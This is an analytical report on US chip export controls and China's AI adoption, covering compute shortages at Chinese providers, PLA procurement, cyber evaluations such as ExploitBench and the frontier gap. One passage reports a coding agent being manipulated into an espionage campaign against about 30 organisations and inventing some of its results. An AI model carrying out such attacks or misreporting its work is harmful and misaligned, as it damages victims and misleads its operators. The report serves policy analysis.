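China gained about 100 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, and more users means more tokens. Nearly all the work of running a chatbot is done in the provider's data centres, whereas a spreadsheet runs on each user's own computer.

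Each question can also take more compute than it used to. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 reasoned step by step before answering, and Rhodium Group notes that it did better with more time, and so more compute, to reason. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer writes about 50 times as much as one that answers straight away.

Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, reading files and running other software, use even more. At each step the model may reread its instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and a whole codebase, as Franzen (2026) explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published figures for two hours of its service on 1 December 2026. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input, about the length of a novel, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek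 Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*. A person typing a question might send 50.

Open-weight models are free to download but not to run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an organisation would need 35 just to hold one copy.

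Developers are also finding ways to do the same work with less compute. When an agent resends text that the model has already processed, the provider can reuse stored results. DeepSeek built its V4.1-Flash model, released in September 2026, to make this cheap. Outside peak hours, it charges $0.003 per million tokens for stored input and $0.15 for new input. Savings like these could in principle outpace the growth in demand. But in early 2025, just after DeepSeek's first efficient models appeared, Rhodium Group predicted that developers would use the new techniques to build bigger models and run more inference, without cutting their spending on compute. DeepSeek's experience fits that prediction so far, since the company was rationing free use two months after V4.1-Flash came out.

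### A control that looks useless at first

A chip control can have no effect one year and a large effect later. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry owns 2,000 chips and has no AI in use. Its engineers can integrate 20 new uses a year, such as a translation service or a repair schedule, and each use needs 50 chips. The number of uses running is the smaller of the number the engineers have integrated and the number the chips can support.

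| End of year | Uses ready | Uses running with 2,000 chips | Uses running with 1,500 chips | Uses lost to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

In the first year, integration limits how much the ministry can use AI. Its 20 uses need only 1,000 chips, so losing 500 from its stock doesn't affect them. By the end of the third year, it has 60 uses ready but only enough chips for 40, even with its full stock.

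An official who assessed the control after one year would find it useless and might lift it. But AI chips last for several years, so chips the ministry bought in the first year would still be working when it needed them in the third. To be effective, the control would have to start before there was evidence that it worked. This also makes the argument hard to test, because someone defending a useless control can always say that it will matter later.

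The result depends on the assumptions. If better software halved the requirement to 25 chips per use, all 60 uses could run on 1,500 chips in the third year, and the ministry would still lose none of them to the control. If agents doubled the requirement to 100 chips, the ministry would already lose five of its 20 uses in the first year. A ministry that could obtain 1,000 new chips a year from somewhere else would never run short. One that did run short would presumably shut down its least useful applications first, so losing a quarter of them would remove less than a quarter of the benefit.

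### Chinese providers ran short in 2026

At least for the most popular AI services, China seems to have moved past the first year of this example. Two days after demand for Kimi K3 began to surge in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as writing of its AI chips, "Our GPUs are feeling it." Moonshot kept serving existing subscribers and promised to admit new ones in batches as it added capacity. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

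DeepSeek has used prices to manage demand. Over the summer it began to charge double at busy times, which *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) compares to electricity markets. In August it announced that it would soon raise all its prices for developers by a "relatively large" amount (Cheng Yu, *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services*, 2026). In September, V4.1-Flash cost about twice as much per output token as V4-Flash had in August, though it is a newer model.

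In November, people using DeepSeek's free chatbot began hitting daily limits, some after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut its maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and stopped people from continuing some old conversations. Users blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, but the company made no announcement. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to choose between training new models, serving paying developers and offering free chat.

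Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, attributes higher prices across the industry to companies wanting a better return on their investment after a long price war, so a price rise alone does not prove that a company is short of chips. The peak charges are better evidence of a shortage, since a company that only wanted more revenue could charge more all day. DeepSeek's peak hours, 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm Beijing time on weekdays, are Chinese office hours, so much of the peak demand probably comes from people using AI at work in China, which is the kind of adoption at issue.

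*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that AI agents have caused a shortage of advanced computing capacity while some weaker chips go underused. It attributes this to incompatible software, poor scheduling and a failure to match supply with demand. At a conference in Shanghai in November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a network company, said that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and that regions with cheap electricity lack customers. He wants the industry to count how many chips are doing productive work, since a chip may be installed and assigned to a customer but still do nothing useful. China could therefore ease some of the shortage by organising its existing chips better.

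Better organisation might not be enough, though. At the same conference, an executive at Tencent's cloud business said that demand for compute was growing three times faster than supply (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). Tencent sells computing services, so it benefits if customers expect a shortage, but buyers are struggling too. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

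It is hard to say how much of this is due to American controls. Shen links Moonshot's trouble to them, and *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Nuying Huang, 2026) reports an analysis in which restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden on Chinese AI. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November it was getting harder for Chinese companies both to rent Nvidia chips abroad and to buy the weaker ones that the rules allow.

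But some of the demand comes from abroad. In one week in November, customers of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models, put 59.2 trillion tokens through a version of V4.1-Flash, more than through any other model. Memory has also become expensive, and China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of one AI card by 20% to 50% in two months. And almost any company might run out of chips in the week it releases a very popular model. The controls probably matter more afterwards, when an American company could buy or rent more chips and a Chinese one may not be able to.

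The shortages have also mostly hurt the users who matter least to providers. DeepSeek restricted free users, and Moonshot turned away new customers. There are no reports of a hospital or a power company losing a service it relied on. Higher prices could hurt adoption more, because small manufacturers in Wenzhou were already complaining that AI cost too much.

### What the PLA asks for

An army might be short of chips when its country's companies are not, or the other way round. The best public evidence on the PLA comes from its purchasing documents. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years, including some more recent than those in CSET's earlier wish-list report. They argue that American chips help the PLA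 in two ways. Chinese companies use them to train models that the PLA then adopts, and the PLA tries to obtain the chips for itself.

Many of the requests are for language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack", and other units wanted help with propaganda and "psychological attack". In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that would run both DeepSeek and Qwen, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which describes a report by two US House committees.

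McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's leading developers would also slow the PLA. That is plausible, but the argument is mainly about training. Chip controls could delay or weaken DeepSeek's next model, but they can't take the current one away from the PLA, because its weights are already public.

The requests for chips bear more directly on adoption. They were also the most common way the PLA sought American compute. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which need a US licence, to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. In July 2025, another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia's H20 chips for a simulation. In July 2024, a unit sought to rent 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide time on Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

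These are small quantities. DeepSeek-70B has about 70 billion parameters, so at one byte each it fits on a single H100, and the laboratory could have run several copies. But sixteen H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what Kimi K3 needs. If the core hours refer to ordinary processor cores, as they usually do for supercomputers, 10 million core hours equal about 1,140 cores running for a year, which a dozen or so modern servers could supply.

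McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they say they can't assess from these documents how much the PLA uses American chips. Like the earlier wish list, the documents don't record deliveries or secret purchases, and many of them require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that more American compute would probably strengthen Chinese military AI, which seems right. But the argument for absorptive capacity still holds if that effect is small, and its size can't be determined from the documents.

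### Does the PLA need American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the spread of AI does not depend on controlled chips. He told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military "simply can't rely on" American technology, because Washington could restrict it at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, because China had provided 13% of Nvidia's sales in the company's most recent financial year at the time, according to Semafor.

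Huang's claim that the PLA would avoid American chips does not fit the evidence well. In October 2025, Reuters reported on two years of patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven civilian universities with a history of defence research. It found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025, the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering described training a system on A100s to detect targets in remote-sensing images. Reuters could not tell whether China had imported these chips before the controls began. But the PLA would not have to depend on American chips in a war even if it had trained its models on them, because it could run the finished models on Chinese ones.

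The PLA seems to be moving that way. Cheung and Lau (2025) report in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that one of its largest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools went to a company from Shanxi province whose computers mainly use Huawei processors.

Huang's claim that China has enough compute for its army is better supported, because many military uses need very little. The AI in Ukraine's guidance modules runs on a small computer inside a drone. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, favours stricter controls but concedes that several military applications, especially in computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), found that researchers with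 links to the PLA have distilled American models into small, specialised ones that can run locally without vast computing resources.

Some Chinese claims that AI can run on modest hardware are not credible. Cheung and Lau cite a paper claiming that DeepSeek is one-eighth the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 and therefore small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's main models at the time had 671 billion parameters, far too many for a drone's computer. The claim could be true only of DeepSeek's much smaller, less capable versions. Writers at a PLA artillery academy, by contrast, said that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms.

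Other uses need more compute. Bresnick lists combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions, and he thinks a lack of advanced hardware may stop the PLA from deploying AI as broadly as it wants. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not verify this, but planners with such a system may soon want to assess far more scenarios, which would take more compute. A senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

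Even fairly broad use might require only a small share of a country's AI chips. Suppose the PLA put a server with eight AI chips in each of 1,000 headquarters. It would need 8,000 chips, which is 500 times as many as the laboratory requested in May 2025 but only about 1% of the 750,000 AI chips that Huawei will reportedly make in 2026. Bresnick cites the 750,000 figure to show how few chips Huawei makes. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the PLA might need two or three times as many. It would need far more if every headquarters ran agents all day, or if secrecy rules forced each unit to keep spare servers that no other unit could use.

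Beijing can also give its army priority for whatever chips the country has. A national shortage would then fall mainly on students, small manufacturers and start-ups. The controls therefore seem more likely to slow the spread of AI through China's offices and factories than through its armed forces, even though American officials justify them largely on military grounds. If Ding and Dafoe are right that an army draws much of its strength from civilian industry, slower civilian adoption would eventually weaken the PLA too, but perhaps only after many years.

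## When does the frontier model itself decide the outcome?

The best case for controlling frontier capability has two parts. First, a better model may lead fairly directly to better results for a team that breaks into computer systems. Such a team has far less to connect than a military headquarters, which has to link a model to maps, radios and a chain of command before getting much use from it, because the team's targets are already software and it can see at once whether an attempt has worked. Second, capable models may take over integration work themselves, in which case weak absorptive capacity would hold a rival back less than it does now.

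### Small teams and software flaws

Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people intervened at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also invented some of its results, so the operators had to check its output by hand.

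The group was using an American company's commercial product, so chip controls did not stop it. The controls matter more when attackers rely on a model trained by a Chinese company, and their effect then depends on how much worse that model is. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the difference for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, a week after its launch.

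The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall ExploitBench score for the American models.

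| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The model mattered a great deal on these tests because the testers gave every model the same tasks and no organisation had to change anything. K3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested. The previous best, GLM-5.2, scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps in the network.

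The comparison may exaggerate how much less useful K3 is to a real attacker. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so someone with no special access might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way through.

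### A lead of several months

The gap is easier to interpret as time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. In mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets a similar result from a combined index of cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to place the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, where closed models were six to seven months earlier.

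Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it caught up with the models that had beaten its predecessor, K3, in July. Moonshot promised to publish the new model's weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, against 33.3% for K3. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The removal evidently reduced the model's hacking ability a little, but K3.1 Pro was still far more capable than K3.

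In a December follow-up, AISI (2026) compared the new model with Mythos 5, one of the two models covered by the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier one. Officials had thought Mythos 5 dangerous enough to keep from every foreigner, but five months later anyone with enough chips could download and run a comparable model. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, since closed models have improved too. But defenders have to worry about what attackers can do, which can grow even if the gap stays constant.

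Chip controls affect small groups mainly through these open-weight models. A criminal gang uses a model somebody else has published, which can be cheap to run, rather than training its own with trillions of parameters. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models they resembled. If a chip shortage delayed Moonshot's next model by three months, every group that depends on Chinese open-weight models would wait three months longer. This is a stronger argument for limiting Chinese training than for limiting Chinese inference.

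### What can defenders do with the time?

A few months' head start helps only if somebody uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make sure defenders would use it by withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and giving it to a very restricted set of partners (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026), were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before others could exploit them.

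Mythos was unusually good at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found it about seven months ahead of the trend, though the margin could plausibly have been anywhere from three to thirteen months. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

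Anthropic's head start over its American competitors was short on some measures. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI found a larger difference on newer and harder tests. Open-weight models took longer to catch up, with about seven months between Mythos Preview's restricted release and the planned publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

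How much defenders gain from such a delay depends on their absorptive capacity. A bank that installs security patches within days could fix most of the flaws Mythos Preview found before an open-weight model found them too. A hospital that updates its systems once a year would gain very little. In this case, what the attacker can do depends largely on the quality of the model, although the victim's readiness is largely a matter of organisation.

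### Most intrusions exploit old weaknesses

Critics of the focus on frontier models can point out that most attackers don't need one. Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that the AI-run campaigns seen up to August 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency attributed the rise largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

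This evidence weakens the case for frontier controls but does little to support controls based on absorptive capacity. If cheap models suffice, withholding the best one will not prevent these attacks. But the attackers also seem to need very little skill or organisation, since they can download both the model and the software that directs it, so a government would have little absorptive capacity to withhold from them. The best remedy for these attacks is ordinary security work by the people who run the computers.

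This pattern may change, because it describes attacks that used the models attackers have had so far. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a significant step up in AI's hacking ability after two models solved the hardest test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Unlike the network that K3 attacked, the test had no flaw planted for the models to find. A month earlier the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had warned that AI could now find long-tolerated flaws on a scale "that was once unimaginable". Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). If attackers begin to break into well-maintained systems, the best model will matter more than it does today.

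How much a strong model matters also depends on who the attacker is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry especially about terrorist groups and small pariah states, which could use AI to do what only great powers could do before. China already has skilled hackers, and a strong model would let it attack more targets at once. That is a real gain, but a smaller change than giving a handful of amateurs the same ability.

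### Weapons

Weapons work is a less clear case. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI models with a virologist's knowledge could help a small group make a biological weapon, and they want governments to track AI chips somewhat as they track uranium. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps than earlier models and made fewer mistakes, but still made several critical errors, which limited how much it could help. That model is now nearly two years old, and current models are much more capable.

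Even with perfect advice from a model, somebody would have to obtain materials, run equipment and notice when an experiment had gone wrong, and people learn much of this by practice. A biological weapon therefore needs more absorptive capacity than a cyberattack, though perhaps only in one laboratory. A new missile or submarine needs far more, because a design is useless without factories, test ranges and trained crews. The best model might shorten the design work on all of these, but it would come closest to deciding the outcome where knowledge was the main obstacle.

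### AI that builds AI

The most ambitious case for controlling frontier capability concerns AI research. AI developers write code, run experiments and study the results, all on computers. If their models can do much of this work, each model will speed up the creation of the next. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the first nation to develop powerful AI, possibly by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but the argument still deserves attention.

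An early lead can grow in research progress even if it stays the same length in calendar time. In a simple example, the leader's models leave the speed of research unchanged for six months, double it for the next six and quadruple it for the six after that. A rival goes through the same stages six months later. The table shows progress in months of research at the original speed.

| Time since the start | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
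|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 months | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 18 months | 42 | 18 | 24 |

If research accelerated, a rival that stayed six months behind could end up trailing by two years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. A gap that is tolerable today could therefore become dangerous even if the leader gained no time. If the rival also had fewer chips for experiments, it might take longer over each stage and fall more than six months behind. It could catch up faster by copying published methods or distilling the leader's models, so the leader would have to keep its best work secret.

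Evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation supports controls on chips even if AI isn't yet accelerating research, because it implies that compute is a main source of progress.

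But a few weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements could both be true if AI's help has so far only offset the rising difficulty of research, so that progress looks steady but would have slowed without it. Or the effect may have grown since DeepMind collected its figures.

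The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, expects much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, every forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress a lot. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had previously forecast much later dates. Their forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so the new dates depend heavily on whether that estimate is right and whether the lab is typical.

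AI research requires little absorptive capacity compared with changing an army. A leading developer is one organisation, its staff know the technology better than anybody, and it doesn't have to persuade military units to change their procedures. The benefits outside the lab depend more on absorption. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up all military innovation, but they also list adapting military organisations to AI among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. A state with a large research lead might still take years to turn it into fielded equipment, unless the AI could help with that too.

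### Can a model do the integration work?

Integration partly involves writing code to connect a model to a database or a radio. If models can write that code, an organisation short of engineers could field AI sooner. Two studies from 2026 are a reasonable, though indirect, test of this because they measured how much AI adds to programmers' output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer. The share later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. But developers told to double their output may have split their work into smaller pull requests. The reversal rate also reflects only mistakes that somebody noticed, and it doesn't measure whether the firm needed the extra code.

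The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Most of the extra coding therefore never became additional finished products, and downloads did not rise to match the additional releases.

A calculation shows how such a large gain can shrink. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77% of the original time, so the same team can release about 30% more. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. The 36% was chosen to fit the study's results, not measured, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. But the calculation suggests that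 models will have to take on testing, review and decisions about what to build before they can replace most of an integration team.

These gains would also help the ministry with 2,000 chips, whose engineers could integrate 20 new uses of AI a year and whose chips could support 40 in total. Unaided, the engineers would reach that limit in two years. They would reach it in about a year and a half with a 30% gain, and in one year if their output doubled. With better models, the ministry would thus run out of chip capacity sooner, and controls on the number of chips would start to constrain it at that point, even if nobody could withhold the models.

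Models good enough for this work would be hard to withhold from China. Constantin reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months in early 2026. If capable models do replace engineers, China's ministries and factories can already use Chinese ones. The substitution argument is therefore a good reason to think that frontier capability matters, but a weaker reason to expect that denying China American models would change much.

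### The organisation as the slow part

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is the most direct reply to the idea that better models will make absorptive capacity unimportant. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

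They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task, such as breaking into a test network or writing a function that has to pass a set of tests, has an answer that a person or program can check. Whether a new supply system suits a brigade is an open-ended question, because the answer depends on what the brigade will face and what its officers will accept. This distinction explains fairly well why AI made such rapid gains in hacking while faster programming produced few extra releases. It also fits the obstacles armed forces report, many of which concern trust and authority more than code.

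Companies may escape these limits more easily than armies. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from an older one that refuses to change. Armies rarely face such competition outside a war. Capable models might therefore spread quite fast through parts of an economy, as new firms replace slow ones, while ministries and armies adapt at their usual speed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could also be wrong about how long open-ended work will stay difficult for AI. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, models will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, including designing a supply system, within a few years. People would still have to let the models act, but a state afraid of losing a war might do so quickly, just as Ukraine cut its approval times after Russia invaded.

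### Which uses need the least absorption?

The table lists the uses of AI discussed so far in rough order, starting with those that require the fewest people to change how they work. The last column is a judgement, since no study has measured all of these uses on one scale.

| Use | Who has to adapt | What else is needed | How much the best model matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | One small team | Modest computing power | A great deal, until open-weight models catch up |
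| AI research | One company | Very large amounts of compute and some human direction | Potentially more than in any other use |
| Mass cyberattacks on badly kept systems | One gang or agency | Ready-made software and cheap inference | Little, since ordinary models suffice |
| Biological weapons | One laboratory | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Considerably, where knowledge is the obstacle |
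| Software development | Programmers, reviewers and testers | Decisions about what to build | Moderately |
| Military targeting and planning | Staff, commanders and data teams | Secure networks and trusted procedures | Moderately |
| Logistics, repair and factory work | Thousands of units or firms | Clean records and new routines | Little, once a model is good enough |

Mass attacks on poorly maintained systems require neither much absorptive capacity nor a frontier model, so they are a weak argument for either kind of export control. The best cases for frontier controls are AI research, the discovery of new flaws in well-protected software, and perhaps biological weapons. These are a small share of what people do with AI, but they include some of the dangers American officials cite when explaining their rules.

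AI research could also change how the other uses in the table rank. If it accelerates as the AI Futures Project expects, models may soon handle much of the testing, data cleaning and planning that now slows software teams and headquarters, so those uses would need less absorptive capacity. If progress stays as steady as DeepMind's index suggested in October, most armies and firms will have capable models for years before they have reorganised enough to use them well.

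## What have the controls achieved, and how have others responded?

Export controls on chips could affect how far Chinese models trail American ones and how widely people in China use AI. Researchers have measured the first outcome many times but have hardly measured the second. A control could affect one without the other. For example, it might delay China's best model by half a year without slowing the spread of chatbots in the country, or raise the price of computing power for small manufacturers without affecting the leading laboratories.

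### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap in months put Chinese models about seven or eight months behind the American frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

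Other estimates are percentages, and they make the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's figure from six months earlier was lower, so the estimates are evidently not on the same scale.

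| Source of the estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages are hard to interpret. Two strong models will both score near the top of a test capped at 100, so the gap between them shrinks even if one still reaches each level months after the other. The gap also depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That month it scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome.

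Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones depend on how one matches the models. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is six months behind if matched to the January model and three months behind if matched to the April one. A line drawn through the American scores would put it nearly five months behind. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the line, which seems sensible because it depends least on when models happened to be released.

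The gap in compute is much wider. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 CNAS index in which the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. If the United States has about ten times as much as China, as RAND estimated in 2025, their shares are roughly 82% and 8%. These shares combine two sources that may count compute differently. For example, a count by location would assign to Malaysia the chips that a Chinese company was renting there.

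### What would the gap be without controls?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because three years of tighter restrictions opened no durable gap, and the gap in fact narrowed. But this compares today's gap with the earlier one, and judging the controls requires comparing it with the gap there would be if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy any chip. The controls account for the whole gap of about seven months if those laboratories would otherwise have drawn level by 2026, and for none of it if they would have been seven months behind anyway.

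Defenders of the controls can make the opposite mistake of crediting them with the whole gap. American developers had other advantages, including $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in 2025, by Stanford's count.

A rough calculation gives the delay the controls might cause. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. If every laboratory also triples its training compute each year, its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows by a factor of 8.5 a year (2.8 × 3). A laboratory with less compute then trails the leader by log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(8.5) years.

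| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months |
| 4 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 13 months |

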